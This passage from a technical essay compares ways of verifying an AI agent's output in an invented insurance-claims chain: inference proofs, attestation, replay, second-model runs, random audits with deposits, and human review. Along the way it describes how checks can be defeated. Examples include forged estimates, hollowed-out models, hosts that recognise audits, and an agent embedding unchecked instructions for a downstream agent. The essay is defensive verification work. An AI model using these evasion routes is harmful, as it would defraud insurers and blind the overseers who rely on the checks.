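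The bigger obstacle is that Solberg's proof covers a modified version of the model that calculates entirely in whole numbers. Solberg uses this version because ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary from run to run. The original and whole-number versions of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token at 86.3% of positions. On two newer Qwen models, the whole-number version stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. That loss is small, but the insurer would have to check whether it is also small on repair estimates. The provider would also have to serve the whole-number version to customers, and v2's certificate would have to name it.

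*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by proving the ordinary floating-point run. The proof covers a random sample of the calculations and allows for rounding. Under the default settings, a host could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every reply and still pass. The guarantee explicitly excludes small changes to the output, so the proof would protect the insurer against a cheaper model but not against a forged amount. Lowering the threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof could still miss the forgery. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by proving only some layers, and tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model, though in a single run.

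For v2, a full proof like Solberg's would supply the missing fact. The seed comes partly from a random value that the client chooses, which helps show that the proof is new. The insurer would still have to match the proof's prompt and output with the ledger. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights, so they suit open-weight models. A provider with secret weights would need a system like FlashProve. Neither kind of proof shows that the estimate is right or that an outside price service gave accurate prices.

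### A proof that two texts match

Zhou proposes a proof that requires much less computation. Someone reruns the model, then proves that the original text and the new one agree at enough character positions. The prover does not have to reveal either text. Proving a match for 1,024 characters took 174 milliseconds, and checking the proof took 1.3 milliseconds. For 4,096 characters, proving took 750 milliseconds.

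The proof is fast because it covers only the comparison. Zhou's version for 1,024 characters has 19,238 constraints, the equations the proof must satisfy, compared with an estimated 10 billion for a whole model. Zhou acknowledges that the proof does not show where the second text came from. An attacker at v2 could submit the false estimate as both texts, and the proof would be valid because the two match. The insurer therefore has to trust whoever did the rerun, as it would without a proof.

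The definition of the comparison also doesn't include a hash of either text. To tie the proof to v2's estimate, the insurer would have to add the hash from the ledger to the statement. Even then, the proof would rely on character matching, whose thresholds are unreliable.

With this kind of proof, an independent auditor with access to the model could rerun v2 and show the insurer that the texts match without disclosing them. The proof works only for one chosen verifier, so the insurer could not give it to a court or regulator as evidence. It does not repair the break at v2 unless the auditor is already trustworthy.

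### Checking an answer from an untrusted solver

All these proofs concern how v2 produced its output. For some tasks, anyone can check the output directly, and then it doesn't matter who produced it. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, applies this idea to solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. If a solver finds a solution, anyone can test whether it meets the conditions. That test can't confirm a solver's claim that no solution exists or that a solution is the best possible. For these claims, Philipp requires a certificate, a list of reasoning steps that a separate checker can follow.

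In one of Philipp's examples, x and y are each true or false, and a solver reports that no choice satisfies all four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate adds two steps. Step 5 states that x must be true and refers to conditions 1 and 2, because if x were false, condition 1 would require y to be true and condition 2 would then fail. Step 6 states a contradiction and refers to step 5 and conditions 3 and 4, because with x true, condition 3 requires y to be true and condition 4 then fails. The checker follows these references without searching, so it can be small enough that a mathematical proof can show it accepts no false certificate.

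AI agents wrote Philipp's checkers and proved them correct, while a person reviewed the specifications. The checkers certified all 3,726 solver answers from one set of programs. Testing also found wrong answers from widely used solvers, including z3 and clasp, and found that three existing proof checkers accepted false proofs.

The same approach would work for v2 if its task were precise enough. Suppose, in an invented case, that the policy pays for the cheapest combination of quotations that covers all the damage to the kitchen. The insurer has four:

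| Contractor | Work covered | Price |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cabinets and worktop | $6,000 |
| B | Worktop and floor | $2,900 |
| C | Floor | $2,200 |
| D | Cabinets | $5,600 |

Agent v2 chooses A and C, for $8,200. As a certificate, it assigns $5,600 to the cabinets, $400 to the worktop and $2,200 to the floor. The insurer's code checks that no contractor charges less than the assigned values of the jobs it covers. B, for example, charges $2,900 for jobs with assigned values of $2,600. Any combination that covers all three jobs must therefore cost at least $5,600 + $400 + $2,200 = $8,200, so v2's choice is the cheapest. This holds even if an attacker chose the contractors and wrote the certificate. (Some problems of this kind need longer certificates, such as those that Philipp's agents added to clasp.)

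The check can still fail if it concerns the wrong problem. Philipp found a solver called Sundance that ignored commands to withdraw earlier conditions, so it produced a valid proof that no solution existed for a problem that still included them. Similarly, if the insurer's code takes the list of quotations from v2, an attacker can leave out a cheaper one and certify the best choice among the rest. The code has to fetch the signed quotations from the insurer's own records.

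Philipp also tested the software around the checkers by planting defects. The checkers rejected every false certificate, but one planted defect made a program print "verified" after its checker had rejected a proof. The insurer should therefore test the code that acts on a checker's verdict as carefully as the checker itself.

A direct check is a good repair when a specification exists and checking a result is easier than producing it. That comparison includes how much software must be trusted and how much expert judgment is needed, as well as computing time. Certifying and validating Philipp's 3,726 answers took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 for the original verification, and for one program the check took about seven times as long. It was still worthwhile because it replaced trust in a large solver with trust in a much smaller checker. There is little to gain if a check needs as much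 expert judgment as the original task.

### Testing results when nobody knows the answer

Research often has no known answer to compare with, but a correct result may have properties that a program can test. Fang Zhou (2026), in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, describes agents that analyse data from an X-ray telescope and write their own analysis tools. (This is a different Zhou from the author of the chain theorem.) Their instructions ask for tests such as these:

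- Running the analysis twice gives the same result.
- Splitting or combining the input leaves the result unchanged.
- The result agrees with trusted software and falls within a plausible range.
- The tool recovers a known signal from artificial data.

To test the checks, Fang Zhou planted 65 defects in the tools. Automatic checks, which included running the tools' tests, caught only 18. They caught all four wrong results that came with a test designed to expose them, but none of the 15 that came with a test that missed the error. A language model from another company then reviewed the remaining 47 defects and rejected all but one. It also rejected 40 of 69 correct changes, mostly because it judged their tests incomplete. Many of these objections identified real weaknesses, but rejecting 58% of good estimates would soon leave an insurer with a backlog.

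A result can also pass every individual test and still be biased. The pipeline reproduced 14 published measurements of the black hole system Cygnus X-1, all within the agreed margin, but all ten that depended on polarisation strength were below the published values. An insurer that allows estimates to differ from its price table by 20% should therefore check whether v2's estimates are consistently too high.

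The insurer could use similar tests on v2. The estimate for two damaged rooms together should be about the sum of their separate estimates, apart from shared costs such as travel. Mentioning an undamaged window should not raise the estimate. Given the description from an old claim, v2 should produce a figure close to that claim's final bill. Like replays of a random sample, these tests are good evidence of v2's usual quality but only weak evidence that the $8,200 figure is right.

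### When a correct result is enough

A direct check can show that a result is correct, but not where it came from. Even after the check on the quotations, nobody can confirm that v2's declared model chose A and C. v3 can still apply the policy terms, because it needs the lowest price that covers the damage, and the check establishes that price from the quotations. The verified chain now starts from the signed quotations and the insurer's specification, and an auditor can rerun the check to confirm the result.

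Knowing where a result came from does not guarantee that it is correct. Fang Zhou's pipeline accepts a number in a report only if it appears in an approved source, such as the recorded output of a tool. If the tool has an undetected error, the pipeline can still accept a wrong number.

Checking the result is enough when the specification covers everything that later steps use and leaves an attacker no way to profit by choosing among valid results. The quotation check meets this standard for the amount, because only one price is the lowest. A rule that accepts any estimate within 20% of a table price does not, because it allows overpayment. The insurer should also pass only the checked fields to v3, because any explanation v2 adds could contain unchecked instructions to v3.

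Sometimes the origin of a result matters even when the result is correct. A contract may permit only one model, or the insurer may be paying extra for a better one. The claimant may have agreed to let only a particular company process the photographs. A correct estimate would not show that v2 met any of these terms. A proof of inference could show which model produced the answer, but not where the host sent the photographs.

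The original v2 works from a description of the damage, with no quotations to compare. If it returns a list of repairs, ordinary code can check the prices against a table, add them up and reject duplicates, but it cannot determine whether water has ruined a cabinet or only stained it. Someone has to judge that part of the estimate, or the insurer has to confirm that the declared model produced it and accept its output.

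## Choosing and combining the checks

An insurer could have an adjuster judge v2's estimate, confirm which model produced it, do both, or choose a cheaper check. The first table compares what each check establishes and requires. The second covers costs, limits and failures.

| Check | What it establishes | Whom or what the insurer trusts | Must the provider cooperate? | Does it work after the step? |
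|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | The result meets a written specification | The specification, its data and the checking program | Only if the result needs a certificate | Yes |
| Attestation | Approved software ran on this input and returned this output | The chip maker, whoever can reach the servers, and whoever reviewed the software | Yes | No |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed model produced this output | The proof system, and whoever approved the committed weights | Yes | Yes, if the provider kept the data |
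| Replay | The declared model gives the same output again | Whoever reruns the model, and the recorded settings | Usually, for settings and access to the model | Yes, while the same version is available |
| Second run on another model | Another model reaches a similar result | The second host, and the models' tendency to make different mistakes | No | Yes |
| Human checkpoint | A named person accepts the result | The reviewer's skill, attention, key and screen | No | Yes |

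| Check | Cost and delay | When it is enough | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check | Usually seconds, sometimes as much as the original step | The specification covers everything later steps use | The program rejects a bad result, but a gap in the specification stays hidden |
| Attestation | 4–8% of throughput on an H100, and about 0.2 seconds per claim after set-up | The insurer needs to know what ran, and attackers can't reach the hardware | Altered software fails appraisal, but a stolen key produces valid evidence |
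| Cryptographic proof | About 6.4 cents and 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens on a 32-billion-parameter model | The insurer needs to know which model ran and won't rely on a chip maker | No valid proof arrives, but a poor model can still pass |
| Replay | Up to one more run | The model repeats itself, and an independent party can run it | The outputs differ, though honest runs can differ too |
| Second run on another model | One more run, and a review when the results disagree | The models rarely share mistakes, and the insurer can afford a missed one | The results differ, but a shared mistake looks like agreement |
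| Human checkpoint | Minutes per result | Results are few, and a person can judge them from the evidence | A missed error looks like any other approval |

Figures for the time and computation these checks take will soon be out of date, especially for proofs. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate, extrapolated from an earlier system, that proving a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, after 23 days of preparing commitments. That estimate assumed a separate proof for every token. A year later, Solberg's system proved a 4,096-token run of a larger model in a minute and a half.

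How much the provider will cooperate depends on the customer. Song rejects replay for the public customers of a closed model because they never hold the weights, the hidden instructions or the random seed. An insurer that sends a provider a thousand claims a day has more bargaining power and may be able to negotiate replay by an auditor both sides accept.

*Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) describes a further weakness of proofs about secret weights. A provider can commit to a large model but fill much of it with zeros and other trivial values, so that a far smaller model inside produces the outputs and the proofs stay valid. Before relying on such proofs, the insurer should ask for estimates with proofs on a set of old claims and compare them with the final bills.

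### The order of questions

The insurer must first decide whether a correct estimate is enough. If a contract names the model, a direct check or an adjuster cannot settle the matter, and only the second and third questions below can lead to a repair. Otherwise, the insurer can work through all five questions in order. The order is based on the two tables, not on any experiment.

1. Can code check the result directly? If so, the insurer needs no evidence about v2 at all. The answer is yes with signed quotations to compare, but only partly with a description of the damage.
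2. Can the insurer arrange evidence before the step runs? This has to come early, because nobody can attest a run that has already finished.
3. Does the model repeat itself closely enough for replay? If honest reruns often differ, a mismatch will mostly create work.
4. Can a competent person judge the result from the evidence? An adjuster can judge a kitchen estimate but not a flood model with a million data points.
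5. Can somebody undo the action that follows? If not, the action has to wait until a check finishes.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that how people delegate a task should depend partly on its verifiability and reversibility. Under this framework, a system may automatically reassign a failed task if its effects are reversible, but must stop or call a person if the task is irreversible and critical.

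They also recommend dividing work until somebody can verify each part, which is good advice for v2. If one agent lists the repairs and ordinary code prices them, the insurer needs an adjuster or an attestation only for the list.

If the first four answers are all no, the insurer should keep v2 out of any chain that pays money automatically. A contract can make this restriction less strict. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent's operator either accepts full liability for everything downstream or halts and asks a person for new authority. An indemnity from v2's host would cover the insurer's loss on a false estimate, but the mark on v2 would have to stay because the indemnity would not show where the estimate came from.

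### What the checks cost at 1,000 claims a day

As an illustration, suppose the chain handles 1,000 claims a day, each agent call costs $0.50, and an adjuster needs four minutes to review an estimate. Each agent then costs $500 a day, and the whole chain costs $2,000.

Reviewing every estimate takes 4,000 minutes a day, or about 67 hours of staff time, which is the full working day of nine or ten adjusters.

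Attestation slows v2's servers. If they lose 4% of their throughput, the same work takes 1/0.96 times as much server time and costs $521 a day instead of $500. With an 8% loss, it costs $543. Attestation adds about $21–43 a day, before any premium for the hardware.

Running v2 twice adds $500, which raises the computing cost to 1.25 times that of the original chain. If the two estimates disagree on 5% of claims, adjusters have 50 to review, which takes 3.3 hours. Running all four agents twice would double the original computing cost. This would cost $1,500 more than repeating only v2 and would add little verification, because the insurer can already check v1, v3 and v4.

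Comparing staff time with computing costs requires assuming a wage. At $40 an hour, reviewing everything costs $2,667 a day, and the second run with its 50 reviews costs $633. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Attestation | Second run, with review of disagreements | Review of every estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $21–43 | $633 | $2,667 |
| Servers lose 39% of throughput | $320 | $633 | $2,667 |
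| An agent call costs 1 cent | Under $1 | $143 | $2,667 |
| An agent call costs $3 | $125–261 | $3,133 | $2,667 |
| 41% of pairs disagree | $21–43 | $1,593 | $2,667 |
| A review takes 30 seconds | $21–43 | $517 | $333 |
| 100 claims a day, and attestation has fixed costs of $200 a day | $202–204 | $63 | $267 |

Reviewing everything is cheaper than a second run when agent calls are expensive or reviews are very short. The 41% in the fifth row is an estimate, based on Zhou's figures, of the share of honest runs that might fail when software compares wording. Comparing only the amounts should produce far fewer disagreements.

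Attestation has the lowest running cost throughout, but it may have high fixed costs, such as specialised servers and staff who review each software version. If these fixed costs are $200 a day, attestation is cheaper than the second run only above about 330 claims a day.

A proof could also compete on price if the whole-number model estimates repairs well enough. At Solberg's 6.4 cents per request, proving 1,000 estimates a day costs $64.

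### What the money buys

The cheapest check may not stop the errors the insurer has. Attestation, for example, catches none of the mistakes that v2's declared model makes.

Suppose 10 of the 1,000 estimates are bad through honest error, and an adjuster catches 70% of the bad ones they review. If the adjuster reviews everything, they catch seven. Suppose instead that the second run uses another model, which repeats four of the ten errors. The other six produce disagreements, and the adjuster catches about 4.2 of those.

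Full review therefore catches 2.8 more bad estimates a day for an extra $2,033, or about $726 each. If a bad estimate typically costs the insurer $4,000, full review is worth the money.

That conclusion depends on adjusters staying alert. In Anthropic's experiment, the share of dangerous commands that testers blocked fell sharply as requests accumulated. If adjusters who review everything catch only 45% of bad estimates, while those who see only 50 difficult cases still catch 70%, full review stops 4.5 bad estimates and selective review stops 4.2. Each additional catch then costs about $6,800, so the second run is the better purchase.

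An insurer could also attest v2 and send adjusters a random 5% of the estimates, for about $155–177 a day. But those 50 estimates would include a bad one only every other day on average, and the adjusters would catch about 0.35 bad estimates a day. The second run costs more because it directs the adjusters to the right claims. A simple rule in code, such as flagging any estimate far from a price table, might do some of that targeting for almost nothing.

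### Reviewing only the disagreements

When two models make the same mistake, the adjuster never sees the claim. Recent measurements suggest that models often make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The questions had only a few options, so agreement was more likely than it would be for a repair estimate. But agreement between estimates also becomes more likely if an insurer accepts any two within 10% of each other.

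Agreement among one model's repeated answers is no safer. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The model is old and the questions were chosen to be hard, so the error rate for kitchens should be much lower. The result is still a reason not to treat repeated answers as a measure of confidence.

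Adding more models to a vote helps only up to a point. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. In a separate test, all the models failed on 12.7% of graduate science questions asked without multiple-choice options. A vote cannot produce the right answer if every model is wrong, so these rates limit how accurate any vote among those models can be. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, and newer models probably fail together less often.

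Chen's limit is less severe for an insurer that sends a claim to an adjuster when its models disagree. If two models give different wrong figures, a vote fails, but the adjuster still gets the claim. The Colombian study supports using several models this way. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer. A competent person comparing the models' answers could find some of the right ones that the vote missed.

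The choice of the second model matters too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or use the same base architecture.

Changing the form of the task can make models a little less likely to make the same mistake. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated programming tasks into formal specifications. When both specifications in a pair were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 10.07% of the time if they were in the same formal language and 5.72% if they were in different ones. On another set of tasks, the rate fell only from 25.23% to 21.88%. The insurer could ask one model for a total and another for a list of materials and hours, then use code to price the list.

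Adjusters should also review some claims on which the models agree. In the cost example, four of the 950 daily agreements are on bad estimates. If adjusters reviewed 20 agreements a day, at a daily cost of $53, they would see two or three bad estimates in a month, which is enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it precisely.

### Random audits with penalties

An insurer can save more by checking only a random sample and penalising a host that fails. *IMMACULATE* (2026) shows that the number of audits needed depends on how often the provider cheats and how good the test is, but not on the total number of requests. If a provider cheats on a share q of requests and the test detects a share p of false answers, the number of audits that leaves a chance η of missing the cheating altogether is

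N = log η ÷ log(1 − qp)

In the paper's example, the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and the test detects only 1% of false answers but never raises a false alarm. A 95% chance of catching the provider then requires about 3,000 audits, which would take an insurer two months at 50 claims a day. If the test detected 80% of false answers, 36 audits would be enough, so the insurer should improve its test before adding audits. A small insurer with 20 claims a day gains less from sampling, because 3,000 audits would take five months even if it audited every claim.

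A verifier can also run a faster test on every claim and use slow methods only on suspicious ones. *TensorCommitments* (2026) reports a method that produces its evidence in 98.6 milliseconds, compared with 803 seconds for an earlier full proof. The verifier needs 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The method detected 96.02% of the changes in the paper's tests, but it does not prove that the whole run was correct.

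The penalty needed to deter cheating is also higher when audits miss some of it. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the condition for deterrence as apF > g, where a is the chance of an audit, p the chance that the audit detects the cheating, F the penalty and g the gain from cheating. In the paper's 70-billion-parameter example, an audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding a single false part. The penalty must exceed 54 times the gain if the auditor examines every job, and 537 times if it examines one in ten.

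For v2, suppose the insurer audits 10% of estimates and detects 80% of forgeries. If the host keeps the money even when caught, the penalty would have to exceed $125,000 to deter a $10,000 forgery, while a $4 penalty would be enough to deter a host from using a cheaper model to save 30 cents. Penalties therefore suit small, repeated savings better than one large fraud.

The calculation changes when the same deposit must cover many requests. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) studies systems that take only part of a provider's deposit after each detected violation. Suppose the host saves 30 cents per estimate, the insurer audits 1% of estimates with a perfect test, and each failed audit costs the host 20% of its remaining deposit. A deposit of $150 seems just sufficient, because the expected penalty per estimate, 0.01 × 0.20 × $150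 = $0.30, equals the saving.

The first failure costs the host $30, the second $24 and the third $19.20. After five failures the deposit is about $49, and the expected penalty for another false estimate is 10 cents. Each false estimate still saves the host 30 cents, so cheating is now profitable.

Shang and colleagues estimate that cheating would raise a provider's profit by 1.5–8% in three existing systems that pass the simple test. Taking the whole deposit after one failed audit would solve this, but it would also punish honest hosts for false alarms. With ten audits a day and one false alarm per 1,000 audits, an honest host would lose its whole deposit about every 100 days.

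One proposal is to audit a provider more often after suspicious behaviour, raise its penalties as its record worsens, and hold its deposit for some time after it asks to leave. In simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31–54% but did not eliminate it under the harshest settings. An insurer with an ordinary contract can more simply require the host to restore the full deposit after each penalty and withhold payment until it does.

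False alarms are also a reason to separate detection from punishment. Alves and colleagues describe light audits, in which a few randomly chosen verifiers rerun an answer but cannot penalise anyone. Only a formal challenge, with a larger committee, puts the deposit at risk. *VeriLLM* (2025) criticises such schemes because no result is final until the challenge period ends. If that period is a week, v4 has to delay the payment or send money that the insurer may need to recover.

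All of this requires that the host cannot recognise an audit, so the insurer should choose which claims to audit only after v2 has answered. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* states the general condition that tests separate honest from dishonest providers only if faking a pass costs a provider more than it gains.

### When one assumption defeats both checks

A second check adds little if the same fault defeats both. The table lists such faults for several plausible combinations. Most entries are inferred from how the checks work, since few experiments have tested combinations.

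| Combination | What can defeat both |
|---|---|
| Attestation of v2 and a rerun in attested hardware | A stolen attestation key, if both use the same type of chip |
| Two models from different companies | A common mistake, or one false price table |
| Second run, with an adjuster for disagreements | A mistake that both models make |
| Proof and replay of the same model | Weights that are poor or hollow from the start |
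| Attestation and an adjuster | Genuine-looking photographs of another kitchen |
| Random audits and a deposit | A host that recognises audits |

Alves and colleagues' dispute process belongs in the first row, because its committee reruns answers inside attested hardware.

Attestation and an adjuster are the strongest pair for the claims chain. They check different things, and attestation depends on hardware and reviewed software, while the adjuster relies on knowledge of kitchens. Forged photographs can still get past both, because every check on v2 starts from the claims file. A visit to the kitchen would address that, but only large claims justify the cost.

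### Zhou's three governance levels

Zhou argues that a system with a fixed computing budget cannot have the most capable agents, the best performance and the strongest security at once. Zhou therefore proposes three levels, and each agent's certificate includes the level that applies.

| Level | Intended uses | Tools the agents may use | Evidence about the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Payments, medical decisions, legal documents | Only tools with limited inputs and outputs | More than 200 replayed prompts, leaving less than 2.3% that could diverge |
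| 2 | Data processing, customer service, writing code | Some open-ended tools, such as running code | 50 replayed prompts per audit, leaving up to 8.9% |
| 1 | Writing, design, looking up information | Any | None, only records for later investigation |

(Zhou's appendix also labels the lowest level "Level 3", but the main text calls it Level 1.)

Declaring a level tells an auditor what to expect, but even Level 3 is too weak for v2. If 2.3% of 1,000 daily estimates could diverge without detection, that would be up to 23 claims a day, worth $230,000 at the policy limit.

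Zhou's reason for expecting Level 3 to be fast also fails for v2. Zhou argues that when inputs are limited, someone can compute every valid answer in advance and check later answers by looking them up. This would work for v3, because whole-dollar estimates up to $50,000 under 20 types of policy give only a million cases. But v2 reads free text, and nobody can list every possible description of a damaged kitchen.

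For payments, Zhou recommends in the appendix a proof that two texts match, which relies on whoever did the rerun. Elsewhere, Zhou suggests proving the model's whole calculation for financial settlement, which suits v2 better. Level 1 is reasonable for an agent that drafts the letter to the claimant, but in the middle of a chain it creates the break that the chain theorem describes.

A minimum check for each action would be more useful than a level for each agent. Tomašev and colleagues call such minimums "safety floors", mandatory checks for actions like financial transactions that nobody may skip to save time or money. In the claims chain, the floor could be that v4 never pays on an estimate that has not passed its own check, whatever level v2 declares.

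### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor deciding whether to accept the $7,700 payment as part of a restored chain should ask the insurer for the following:

1. The record of the break at v2, the reason for it, and whether the repair was meant to establish the origin of the estimate or its correctness.
2. The evidence for this claim, meeting the five conditions for a boundary. A good result on other claims is not a substitute.
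3. The new starting point of the verified chain, with the name of each person, company or device that the insurer now trusts.
4. Results from deliberate tests of the check, such as planted false estimates, old evidence under a new nonce and a substituted model. These should include false alarms as well as misses.
5. For sampled checks, the rule for choosing claims, proof that the choice came after v2's answer, and every result, including checks that never finished.
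6. For combined checks, a list of everything that both depend on.
7. The date of the last change to v2's model, software or price data. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* recommends that a new version cancel earlier evidence about an agent's quality, and the insurer should apply the same rule to its own tests.
8. Evidence about any supplier that v2 used. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent submit its suppliers' signed attestations with its own work, so that the auditor can examine how well v2 checked them.
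9. Timestamps showing that the check finished before v4 received the payment credential. If it finished later, the auditor needs a record of any money the insurer had to recover.
10. A new walk through the ledger that starts from the repair and confirms v3 and v4.

If any of these is missing, the auditor should leave the mark in place and record which statement about the payment still lacks support. If all are present, the conclusion should still name the starting point. The auditor should write "the $7,700 follows from an estimate that a named adjuster approved" rather than "the chain is verified," because only the first can be tested later.
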